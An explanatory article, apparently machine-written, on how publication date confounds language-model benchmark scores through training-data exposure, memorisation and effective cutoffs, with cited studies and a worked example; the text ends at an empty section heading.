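# Publication date as a confound in language-model benchmarks: why older works can be easier, and how to build recent, hard test sets

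## What is the publication-date confound?

The publication-date confound is a source of error in tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks take their questions from works that have been public for years, such as novels, exams, journal articles, programming contests and puzzles. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 38.2% drew on human exams or other pre-existing sources. A model's training data usually includes many copies of an older work, along with comments on it. The model can then score well because the work is familiar, and the score doesn't separate familiarity from ability.

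In statistics, a confound is a factor that varies with the one being studied and can produce the same result. Suppose two classes take the same exam, but one has already practised on it. If that class scores higher, the cause could be better teaching or the practice, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Training, exposure and memorisation

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web and books, called the pretraining corpus. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly a token, which may be a piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually came next becomes a little more probable. In symbols, training reduces the sum of −log p(next word | preceding words) over the corpus. The model learns grammar, arithmetic and the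 plot of *Emma* through these same small adjustments, with no separate step for storing facts. A passage that appears a thousand times in training therefore contributes to the adjustments a thousand times.

Developers remove some of the repetition in the text they train on. For example, Anthropic (2026) lists deduplication among the methods it used to clean Claude Sonnet 5.5's training data, which includes public internet material. Deduplication removes copies, but a review, a study guide and a forum argument about the same book are different texts, so all three may stay.

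The training cutoff is the date the developer gives as the end of the training text. For Claude Fable 5, it is January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. This date is a rough guide to what a model knows. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* gave July 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data, but January 2025 as the date through which the model's knowledge was most reliable. The effective cutoff, the date up to which the corpus covers a given kind of text well, is often earlier than the stated cutoff.

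Exposure is the amount of text in a model's training data that states, copies or discusses a work. It can lead to memorisation, which means the model can reproduce a text, or an answer about it, because that text or answer was in its training data. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration using cloze questions, in which a model must fill in a word or name missing from a passage. The researchers took short passages from 571 works of fiction, each passage containing a single personal name, and blanked out the name. One of the researchers, working from the passages alone, got none right. GPT-4 restored 98% of the names from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

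Contamination is narrower than exposure. It means that the training text contains test items, their answers or close variants. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also counts close variants as contamination. But a question can be new even when the work it is based on is old. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) puts this case in a separate category, "derivative" contamination, and gives the example of a private clinical-genomics benchmark whose questions came from published case reports. The questions were never leaked, but keeping them secret did not help because the reports were already on the web.

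The familiarity gain is how much higher a model scores on a work it has been exposed to than it would on an equally hard work that was new to it.

### How a date affects a score

Publication date affects a model's score only through other things that vary with it. Older works have had more time to gather copies, quotations and commentary, which increase the model's exposure to them and so raise its score. But works from different years also differ in difficulty, style and subject, and each of these can change the score independently of exposure. A Victorian novel has longer sentences than a recent thriller, for example, and programming contests may get harder as contestants improve. Chang and colleagues also suspect that a book's popularity explains both how many copies of it are on the web and how well GPT-4 remembers it, and the old books that test builders choose are mostly ones that people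 still read.

A biology benchmark shows exposure and subject at work in the same data. De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AssayBench*, built 1,920 prediction tasks from public CRISPR screens, experiments that alter many genes to see which ones change a cell's behaviour. They then ran a regression of Gemini 3 Pro's scores on publication year, citation count and type of experiment. Citations largely explained the apparent effect of year. That fits a date working through exposure, since other texts repeat a much-cited result. (A much-cited experiment may also be a cleaner one, with more predictable results, so the regression does not settle the matter.)

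The subject of the experiments also changed. Screens of cell growth and survival made up 70.1% of the tasks from before 2021 but only 13.1% of those from after 2021. Models predicted these screens best, probably because the same essential genes turn up in many of them. Performance would therefore tend to be lower on newer screens than on older ones, even for a model that had read about none of them.

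Publication date can confound measurements of ability, because a model may have seen older works in training, and measurements of that exposure, because older and newer works may differ in difficulty. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzling-Bench*, collected 23,777 puzzles from a community website, 254 of them posted after the stated cutoffs of six of the nine models they tested. They say that results on these recent puzzles cannot distinguish exposure from a change in difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports a similar check on GPT-4.1. The model did 1.6 points better on the earlier test periods, with an uncertainty interval from −5.3 to +8.5. The study does not conclude from this result that its benchmark is free of contamination, because the two groups also differed in their numbers of papers and perhaps in difficulty, and a stated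 cutoff does not show which documents were in the training data.

### A step at the cutoff and a gradient before it

People often confuse two patterns that have different causes and remedies. Post-cutoff decay is a step down in a model's scores from items released before its training cutoff to items released after it. An age gradient is a gradual rise in scores with the age of the work, among works from before the cutoff.

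The age gradient and the step at the cutoff can each occur without the other. If the corpus covered every year before the cutoff equally well, scores would stay level up to the cutoff and then drop. If all the works in a test were published well before the cutoff, scores could show a steep gradient and no step. Replacing Victorian novels with novels from 2015 may flatten an age gradient, but the replacements could all still be in the training data. Getting past the step requires a recent set, meaning one whose source works first became public after the cutoffs of all the models under test.

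Both patterns appear in software. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested models on the public functions in 29 releases of three Python libraries. It separated functions that stayed the same throughout from those that changed, appeared or disappeared. For models whose cutoffs fell within the range of releases, scores on the changing functions dropped by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it. Scores on the unchanging functions stayed flat. GPT-5.5, whose cutoff is later than every release in the test, still did worse on changing functions as the releases got newer. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code using each version had accumulated by training time. The test measures knowledge of the libraries directly, so it provides little evidence about how much exposure helps with questions that require reasoning.

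*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) treats the two patterns as one. It says better scores on older exams "would prove data leakage", then looks for a decline in recent editions relative to each model's cutoff, and finds no consistent one. Better scores on older exams would be an age gradient, while a decline after the cutoff would be a step. Differences in exam difficulty could produce either pattern, the gradient if older exams were easier and the step if later exams were harder.

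A step and an age gradient need different evidence. Evidence for a step comes from comparing items just before and just after the cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) study models "forecasting" events that have already happened. They assume that legitimate knowledge drifts smoothly with time while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump there indicates memorisation. The case is stronger if several models each show a jump at their own cutoff, because there is no reason for the questions to become harder on a different date for each model. Even so, a drop may not prove memorisation. *Test of Time* (2025) reports one on cloze questions but none on model-written questions from the same papers. Evidence for an age gradient has to come from works that all predate the cutoff, with a measure of each work's exposure, such as copies or citations,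 and a control for difficulty.

The way scores are plotted can also hide a sudden drop. *InteractBench* (2026), a set of competitive-programming problems, reports the average score on all problems from a given year onward, and finds no sudden drop for any of six models as that year advances. But this kind of average makes a sudden drop look gradual, because older problems leave it one year at a time. The smooth curves are therefore compatible with a sudden drop, a gradual decline or a steady rise in problem difficulty.

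### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, 80% of the items are about old works, 20% are about recent ones, and the two groups are equally hard. Model A can answer 60% of items it has never seen, and it recalls the answers to 40% of the old items. Model B is better, answering 66% of unseen items, but it recalls the answers to only 10% of the old ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ability (unseen items) | 60% | 66% |
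| Answers recalled (old items) | 40% | 10% |
| Score on old items | 76% | 69.4% |
| Score on recent items | 60% | 66% |
| Overall score | 72.8% | 68.7% |

On old items, a model correctly answers everything it recalls, plus its usual share of the rest. With ability *a* and recall rate *r*, the score is *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*. For Model A that is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.76. The familiarity gain is the score minus *a*, or *r*(1 − *a*), which is 16 points for Model A and 3.4 for Model B. The test ranks the weaker model first, and would do so whenever old works made up more than about 48% of the items.

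Recall would still distort the comparison if both models were equally familiar with the old works. If each recalled 40% of the old answers, Model B's lead on old items would shrink from 6 points to 3.6, because the weaker model has more wrong answers that recall can correct.

The arithmetic assumes that Model A is equally likely to recall an answer whether or not it could have worked it out. If it recalled only answers it could have worked out, it would gain nothing and score 60% on old items. If it recalled exactly the answers it could not work out, it would score 100%. The familiarity gain therefore depends on which answers a model recalls as well as how many.

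Model rankings shift in practice. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models to estimate probabilities for yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcomes. Douven compared the models' ranking on 208 questions, many of which had resolved before some models' cutoffs, with their ranking on 94 that resolved after every model's cutoff. The rank correlation between the two was 0.532, where 1 would mean the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 2nd to 9th, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 14th to 6th.

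Some of that reshuffling is probably noise. On the 94 later questions, the simple average of the models' forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A ranking of models with so little skill cannot be very stable. The direction of the bias is more reliable than the exact rankings. *WorldReasoner* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, also warns that models with recent cutoffs can look artificially strong, because many of its questions were already under way during their training period.

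### Where it matters and where it does not

People mostly use test scores to judge how a model will do on work it has not seen. A hospital wants to know how a system will handle next year's patients, and a forecaster wants to know how fast ability is growing. A fixed benchmark misleads the forecaster because each new generation of models has a later training cutoff. More of the test then falls within the training period, so scores can rise even if ability does not.

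Developers also use scores to make safety decisions. Anthropic combines many tests into a capability index, on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. It used comparisons between the two models to conclude that Sonnet 5.5, like Opus 5.5, stays below its higher threshold for autonomous AI research. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, it relied on automated tests alone to judge ability related to chemical and biological weapons. There is no sign that familiarity distorted these results. But the argument that one model is no more capable than another depends on the tests ranking them correctly, which doesn't happen in the example of Models A and B. Bean and colleagues warn more generally that benchmarks weakly linked to what they are meant to measure can misdirect research and leave policy without sound evidence.

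A model's familiarity with the test material is not a problem when people will use the model on similarly familiar material. A reader who wants to discuss *Pride and Prejudice* benefits from a model that knows the book and two centuries of argument about it, and a programmer benefits from one that has seen a lot of NumPy code. A test on well-known works suits both of them, and removing the gain from familiarity would make the score less useful. A scholar who plans to run a model on thousands of forgotten novels needs a different test because, as Chang and colleagues caution, a model's performance on memorised books is a misleading guide to its performance on others.

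## Why does a training corpus favour older works?

People can keep copying and writing about a work for years after it is published. When a developer collects a corpus, a novel from 2005 has had two decades to accumulate copies, reviews, study guides and arguments about it, while a novel from last spring has had a few months. The difference is largest for works that people keep discussing, and the extra years may add nothing for a work that everyone forgot.

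### Copies and commentary

The simplest form of exposure is a copy of the text itself. Websites repost popular material, and a corpus built from the web includes the reposts along with the original. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) searched nearly four trillion tokens of open training data for copies of Wikipedia pages. One corpus, RefinedWeb, excluded everything hosted at Wikipedia's own address but still contained Wikipedia text that other sites had copied.

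A model can learn a good deal about a book from commentary, even if the book itself is missing from its corpus. A review retells the plot, a study guide explains the characters' motives, and a journal article sums up an earlier argument before disputing it. For some questions, commentary is more useful than the original. If a test question is about the weak point in a philosopher's argument, the original paper probably doesn't name it, but twenty years of replies may.

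How much age adds to a model's exposure to a work depends on how long people keep discussing it. Two hypothetical novels each prompt 100 web pages of discussion in their first year. Discussion of one halves each year, so its total after *n* years is 200 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) pages, which is 194 after five years and never more than 200. Schools adopt the other, which keeps prompting 100 pages a year, so it has 500 pages after five years and 5,000 after fifty.

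Copyright law also favours older works. In the United States, books published before 1931 are now in the public domain, so anyone may post or collect the full text, and volunteers at Project Gutenberg have put tens of thousands of old books online. Because the public domain has a single cutoff date, it can't explain a difference between novels of 1975 and 2015. Copyright can also keep recent text out. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, supplies much of the text in open corpora. According to Cheng and colleagues, it removed *New York Times* articles from its recent releases over copyright concerns and stopped collecting them. Corpora can still get older articles from its older releases, but they can't get newer ones from Common Crawl.

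Deduplication doesn't cancel the advantage of age, because it leaves commentary on older works in place and misses many copies. C4, a corpus built from a single crawl in April 2019, was deduplicated by keeping only one instance of any repeated three-sentence passage. Cheng and colleagues still found two documents in it that differed only in their spacing, and they found exact duplicates in RedPajama, another open corpus.

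Deduplication can make a model's knowledge older. The Pile, a corpus from 2020, includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times to give it extra weight. Deduplicating the corpus removed that extra weight, so older copies from web crawls had more influence. Models trained on the deduplicated version therefore had knowledge of Wikipedia that matched an earlier date.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

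A web crawler saves the current version of a page, however old the text is, and later crawls may save the same page again. New crawls therefore contain a lot of old text, which is one reason a model's effective cutoff can fall well before its stated one. RedPajama included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the corpus were versions from before 2023.

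Cheng and colleagues located effective cutoffs by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. For a text of *N* tokens, it is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log p(next token | preceding tokens)). They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and averaged each model's perplexity across the pages for each month. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Because they compared versions of the same pages, differences in subject and difficulty mostly cancel out.

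For models trained on the Pile, the lowest point fell in March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the Pile includes three times. For the RedPajama model, it fell in mid-2019, almost four years before the date of its Wikipedia copy, because older versions of Wikipedia pages from the crawls outnumbered the new ones.

This method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which many developers don't release. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, instead ask models about the news. They had DeepSeek-V3 draft about 8,400 questions from news articles, checked these by hand, and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025. DeepSeek-V3 also marks each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. An algorithm then divides the marks, in date order, into stretches with different averages.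 A drop in the average from one stretch to the next indicates a possible cutoff.

On their public leaderboard, Pęzik and colleagues give these results for four models released in the second half of 2025:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Detected drops | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Jan 2025 | Dec 2024 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 1.68 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5 | Sep 2024 | Jun 2024, Oct 2024 | 1.74 | 1.77 | 1.76 | 1.08 | 0.07 |
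| Claude Opus 4.5 | Aug 2025 | Aug 2022, Jan 2025 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 0.27 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 | Aug 2023 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge of major news stays almost level for nearly four years, then drops sharply within about a month of its stated cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5's score falls more gradually, from 1.50 for December 2024 to 1.09, 0.62 and 0.21 for the next three months, although its stated cutoff is August 2025. The gap between this decline and the stated cutoff is close to the six months that Anthropic gave for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The score of gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that anyone can download, drops almost a year before its stated cutoff.

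Some of these drops may have little to do with the corpus. Developers train models to decline questions about recent events, and a refusal scores zero even if the answer was in the training data. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 46.8% of questions about the period from February 2023 to December 2024, which partly explains its lower score there. The leaderboard also shows a drop at February 2023 for more than a dozen models, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and others. These models have different stated cutoffs, so the shared date suggests either that the later questions are harder or that the developers relied on a common source that has less material from around then onward.

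### Text from a year and text about a year

Crawls cover recent years more densely, which should favour recent works. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, compared three open corpora by year of crawl. In 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage, the number of distinct websites doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two. The typical document also grew longer over the years.

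The year of a crawl is the year its text was collected, which may be long after the text was written. A 2024 crawl may contain a 2011 blog post about a 1925 novel. That post counts as 2024 text in the corpus's records, and it adds to a model's exposure to the novel. A bigger crawl therefore brings in more text about works of every age.

A simple model shows when a corpus would contain more discussion of recent works than of older ones. Let *N*(*w*) be the amount of text in the corpus that people wrote in year *w*, and let *f*(*a*) be the share of a year's writing that discusses a given work *a* years after its publication. For a work from year *y* and a corpus that ends in year *c*, exposure is the sum of *N*(*w*) × *f*(*w* − *y*) over all years *w* from *y* to *c*. If people discuss a work only in its first months, exposure depends mostly on *N*(*y*), and growth in the web gives recent works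 more exposure. If discussion lasts for decades, the sum has more terms for older works. In both cases the newest works lose exposure because the corpus ends before much of the discussion takes place.

News should be closer to the first case and scholarship to the second, and results from Thomas and colleagues fit that pattern. They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, and both did better on the more recent articles. On a test of predicting which papers a scientific article cites, covering 2012 to 2025, both did worse on newer articles. Difficulty may also have changed over those years, so neither trend can be attributed to exposure alone. But the news result shows that scores can rise towards the present even among items that all predate the cutoff.

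Thomas and colleagues also trained small models (411 million parameters) on one crawl year each and tested them on every other year. They measured how much higher each model's prediction error was than that of a model trained on the test year itself. This extra error grew with the gap between the training and test years. It was larger when the training year came first, probably because a 2022 crawl still contains many pages that were online in 2015, while a 2015 crawl contains nothing written later. The experiment extended earlier work such as *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), which also varied the years of the training and test text.

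### Shuffled and time-ordered training

The most direct evidence on text about a given year comes from Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*. They trained two 6-billion-parameter models, each on 2.5 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. One model received crawls from 2020 to 2024 in random order, the usual practice. The other received crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order, about 315 billion tokens per year, and the researchers saved a copy of it after each year's data.

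The researchers built the test from 7,167 changing facts about well-known subjects in Wikidata, a public database. One question asks who was head coach of the Charlotte Hornets in a given year. The answer is James Borrego for 2019 and Charles Lee for 2024. Each question offered up to four answers, most of them correct for some other year, and the researchers checked which one the model assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would score about 25%.

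The shuffled model did best on facts from 2015 and 2020, and its accuracy on facts from 2024 was almost at chance. Every page it trained on came from a crawl made in 2020 or later, so it can only have learned the 2015 facts from older pages that were still online or from newer pages about the past. Longer training barely changed the pattern. Fabre and colleagues suggest that older facts had appeared more often across the crawls, but they didn't count the repetitions.

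The time-ordered model scored 38.6% on facts from 2024 and 34.1% on those from 2018. Each of its saved copies did best on facts from the year just before that copy's training ended. *Sequential Helium 6B*, the page for the released model, gives both models an average of 77.0 on a set of general tests, so training in time order did not reduce general ability. The order of training therefore matters as well as the amount of text, and the usual shuffling removes an advantage that recent facts could have had.

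The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the time-ordered model was trained on a full extra year of crawls, and pages from 2025 contain a lot of information about 2024. The extra year is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the copies saved in earlier years also did best on recent facts without such an extra year.

A larger problem is that the old and new versions of these facts conflict. When a team changes its coach, every old page naming the previous one makes the model more likely to answer wrongly. A new novel doesn't make pages about older novels out of date. The experiment supports the claim that crawls contain a great deal of text about earlier years, but the fall to chance in 2024 probably overstates how poorly a model would answer questions about a recent book.

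### New words and news events

New words don't usually replace old ones, and researchers can count how often each word appears. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 recently coined Korean words and dated each by its earliest known use. In one test, models had to define words first recorded in 2020 or later, without an example of their use. Among words collected from the web, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training data runs to February 2026, defined 69% of those from 2020 but only 42% of those from 2025. Across five models, accuracy on words from each model's own cutoff year ranged from 13% to 30%.

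Kim and colleagues also counted how many documents in a collection of 12.8 million mentioned each word. The median was 6 documents for words up to a year old at a model's cutoff, 7 for words two to four years old, and 14 for words of five years or more. Among words of similar age, models did better on those with more mentions. When the researchers estimated the effects of age and mentions together, accuracy rose by 5.5 points for each step on a logarithmic scale of mentions, and by another 3.5 points for each year of age.

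The 3.5-point estimate does not fully separate the effect of age from that of exposure. Kim and colleagues caution that their counts are only a proxy for what the models saw in training. Most of their documents date from 2017 to 2024, and the models trained on far more text. Because the counts measure exposure imperfectly, the estimated effect of age includes some of the effect of exposure. The older words in the collection may also be easier to work out from their parts. At 3.5 points a year, a fifty-year-old word would gain an impossible 175 points, so the estimate can't be extrapolated to decades from a test in which no word is older than 2020.

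The gradient also shrank when the researchers gave models a sentence using the word. This is consistent with an advantage in recall, which matters less when the question supplies some of the missing information.

Major events show a different pattern. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on more than 23,000 questions built from Wikipedia's yearly summaries of events from 2015 to April 2025. Accuracy was roughly stable across 2015–2017, 2018–2020 and 2021–2022, then fell for 2023–2025, when the models reached their training cutoffs. Gemini 3 Pro's results on the news questions show much the same pattern, a drop with little or no decline before it.

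Part of that stability could come from the choice of questions. The number of questions per country varies a lot between periods, and accuracy varies by country. Mexico, for example, supplies 1,460 of the 6,459 questions for 2018–2020 but only 50 of the 2,787 for 2015–2017. The older events also had to have a source still online when Almeida and colleagues collected them, which may have excluded less familiar events.

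Even so, the difference between events and new words makes sense. An election or an earthquake produces thousands of articles within days, so a model trained soon afterwards may have seen enough to answer a simple question about it. A slang word with six mentions has not yet appeared often enough, so each further year of use helps. Most novels and journal articles probably get coverage somewhere between the two, and the first years after publication should matter most for them.

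These tests go back no further than 2007. They provide good evidence that corpora have thin coverage of the last months or years before a cutoff, and some evidence of a longer gradient for lightly covered material. They don't show that a model answers questions about a novel from 1890 more accurately than questions about one from 1990. The reasons to expect this are the long build-up of commentary and free access to old texts, but only tests on the works themselves can settle whether it is true.

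### Old works with little exposure

People have had more time to write about older works, but a work's age doesn't guarantee that they did. In the coaching test and others like it, Fabre and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a subject appears in training text. When their time-ordered model had to write out its answers about 2024, it scored about 0.4 out of 1 on the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 on the less popular half. These questions were all about the same year, so age can't explain the difference.

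Place has a similar effect. For events before 2023, which could have appeared in all nine models' training data, Almeida and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between a country's GDP and the models' accuracy. In nine of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the United States. A corpus may contain less text about a 2016 event in the Democratic Republic of Congo than about a minor American story from 2022.

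How much detail a question asks for also matters. Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024), in *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, found that models did poorly on detailed questions about the past as well as on fairly new information. Thousands of pages can repeat the outcome of a much-discussed event while very few mention its details.

A forgotten Victorian novel may be free to copy but exist online only as one uncorrected scan, with no reviews or study guides. A corpus collected in 2025 could easily contain more text from and about a 2024 bestseller.

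## How does exposure raise a score?

Exposure helps a model only if the training text is relevant to the question. A model can train on a thousand reviews of a novel and still be unable to answer a question about what a minor character was wearing in chapter six. It may learn the text of the work, the answer to the test question, or facts about the work from other sources. Exposure may also just make the work easier for the model to process.

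### Four routes to a right answer

The table uses a hypothetical test on *Pride and Prejudice*.

| What the model took from training | Example question | Would showing it the novel remove the advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the text | Which word completes "in possession of a good fortune, must be in want of a ..."? | Yes. Any model can look it up. |
| The question and its answer | An old exam question on the tone of the opening sentence, with four options | No. The model still remembers which option is correct. |
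| Facts from commentary | Whom does Charlotte Lucas marry, and why do critics disagree about her choice? | In part. The marriage is in the novel, but the critics are not. |
| Easier reading | What does Mr Collins want from Elizabeth in this passage? | Mostly not. A model that already knows the characters needs less from the page. |

Test builders sometimes give every model the text so that none benefits from having seen it before. This works for questions about a missing word or the plot, but a model that remembers the answer key still has an advantage.

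A model may also have several ways to answer the same question. Suppose a test asks for the weakest premise in John Searle's "Chinese room" argument, a 1980 attack on the idea that running a program is enough for understanding. The journal that published Searle's article printed more than twenty replies alongside it. A model could take its answer from the article, one of those replies, or a student quiz, or it could work the answer out by thinking about the argument. The answer might look the same in each case.

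### How much text models can recite

Recall of exact wording is the easiest route to measure, because researchers can compare a model's output with the original. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-Neo models the openings of passages from the Pile, their training corpus, and counted how often a model reproduced the next 50 tokens (about 25 words) exactly.

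The share of passages that a model could continue rose log-linearly with the size of the model, with the number of times the passage occurred in the corpus, and with the length of the opening. Log-linear growth means that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always adds the same amount to the result. Here, ten times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) added 19 percentage points:

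share reproduced = constant + 19 × log₁₀(number of parameters)

Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 5.7 points (19 × 0.301), whether it grows from 1 to 2 billion parameters or from 3 to 6 billion. The line must flatten eventually, because a share can't exceed 100%. The 6-billion-parameter model also reproduced more passages when given a longer opening, 33% with 50 tokens and 65% with 450.

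These levels are high because Carlini and colleagues chose many heavily repeated passages. In a random sample of the Pile, the largest model could finish about 7% of 1,000-token passages and the smallest about 4%. Good guessing explains little of the main result. GPT-2, which was trained on different text, completed about 6% of the chosen passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

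Newer models also memorise more as they get larger. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that memorisation grows near-log-linearly with size within model families, but at very different rates from one family to another. OLMo 3 memorised less than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, despite being more capable. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that larger models memorise faster even when the sequences have no statistical structure, so their advantage can't come only from modelling language better.

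Model size is a poor predictor of memorization across model families. Carlini and colleagues found that the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, whose deduplicated training data overlapped with the Pile, reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters. Exposure to the same older test could therefore raise the scores of two equally capable models by very different amounts.

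### How unevenly models retain books

Averages over a corpus hide large differences between works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. The study counted a 50-token passage as memorized if the model, given the text just before it, had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it word for word. Ordinary prose that a model has not seen almost never meets that threshold.

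By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, retained about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book, 49% of *The Alchemist*, 12.5% of *Beloved* and roughly 0.4% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. The figure was under 2% for most of the 200 books and about 0.6% for a random sample of passages from the whole collection.

Age doesn't explain this spread. Llama 3.1 70B retained essentially all of *1984*, published in 1949, but none of the models retained more than scraps of *The Third Man*, published a year later. This is only one pair of books, but it fits the idea that age matters because works collect copies and quotations over time. The same effect appears within a single book. The seven largest models, from several companies, all retained the same two parts of *Beloved*, and both contain quotations that many websites repeat.

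The models also retained different amounts of *Harry Potter*. At a stricter threshold of one in a hundred, Llama 3.1 70B retained 91% of the book, the older Llama 1 65B 25%, and the smaller Pythia 12B 0.4%. All three had Books3 in their training data, so a book's presence in a corpus is a poor predictor of how much of it a model can recite.

As a check, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. The only part of *Great Big Beautiful Life* that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized was the copyright notice, standard text that appears in many other books.

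For *Beloved*, the retained share rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the model had 800 tokens of preceding text instead of 50. So when a test includes an extract, the extract gives every model some information, but it can also help a model that memorised the book to recall what comes next.

### What happens when researchers add the copies themselves

A weakness of studies of finished models is that a common passage may also be easy to predict. To separate the two, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models from scratch. Both models in a pair learned from the same web text, but one also received extra documents, including benchmark questions with answers. The researchers randomly chose whether each question would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Differences in difficulty between old and new questions therefore can't explain the result, although they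 could in most of the comparisons by date.

Zhang and Stadie later reanalysed the published scores for the largest pair of models, each with 8 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of text. They averaged the scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, and corrected for a small gap between the two models on questions that were in neither model's training text.

| Copies of the question and answer in training | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
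|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 1.1 | 7.5 | 20.7 | 38.0 | 40.3 |

The uncertainty interval for the effect of a single copy includes zero, but sixteen copies raise a score by more than many of the gaps between competing models on a leaderboard. A popular exam question could easily have that many copies online.

Each fourfold increase in copies adds 6.4, then 13.2, then 17.3, and finally only 2.3 points, so the gain isn't log-linear over this whole range. Some flattening is unavoidable, because recall can only correct answers that would otherwise be wrong, as in the example of Models A and B. This also explains the finding in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) that copies of hard questions distort a score more than copies of easy ones. Zhang and Stadie also saw larger gains on harder questions when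 they planted outcomes in the training text of a forecasting model. A hard old benchmark therefore leaves more room for a familiarity gain than an easy one.

The number of copies isn't enough to predict the gain for today's commercial models. In the Hubble experiments, the same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, where even one copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which would dilute each copy much further. But larger models memorise from fewer copies, which has the opposite effect. The experiments are strong evidence that exposure raises scores and that more copies raise them further, but the exact figures are specific to the models tested.

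Memorisation also depended on when the extra documents appeared. When they appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model no longer showed signs of having memorised them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run. Training data is usually shuffled, so a single copy of an obscure book could appear at any point and the model may later forget it, while a book with hundreds of copies appears throughout training.

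### What commentary adds

People who write about a book mostly put its contents in their own words. The Hubble experiments imitated this with biographies of invented people, including their birthplaces, universities and jobs. One model was trained on exact copies of each biography, and another on the same facts in different wordings.

When the test supplied everything about a person except one fact, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies chose the missing fact correctly every time, while the one trained on reworded copies did so 89% of the time. When the test supplied only the name, the model trained on reworded copies was better at picking out the person's details, at least at high numbers of copies. Varied retellings seem to make a fact easier to retrieve from an unfamiliar question, which is what benchmarks usually require.

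Commentary seems to add much less to word-for-word recall. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and obscure Project Gutenberg books, varying the number of copies over the same range for both. They expected the model to memorise the popular books better, because people discuss them more. The smaller model showed no noticeable difference, and the larger one recalled the popular books only slightly better. So a model may be able to answer questions about the plot and reputation of a book it can't reproduce word for word, and a low figure from Cooper and colleagues doesn't rule out a familiarity gain on questions about *Sandman Slim*.

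Larger models also recall more facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall rose log-linearly with size across 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, and linked recall to how frequent a topic is. Size explained about 79% of the variation in recall between those models. Llama models did better than their size predicted, while Gemma and Qwen models did worse.

The question format affects how much of this knowledge shows up in a score. In the biography tests, models chose the correct fact from a list more reliably than they produced it without one. A model can therefore answer a multiple-choice question correctly from a memory too weak to answer an open question.

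### Easier reading

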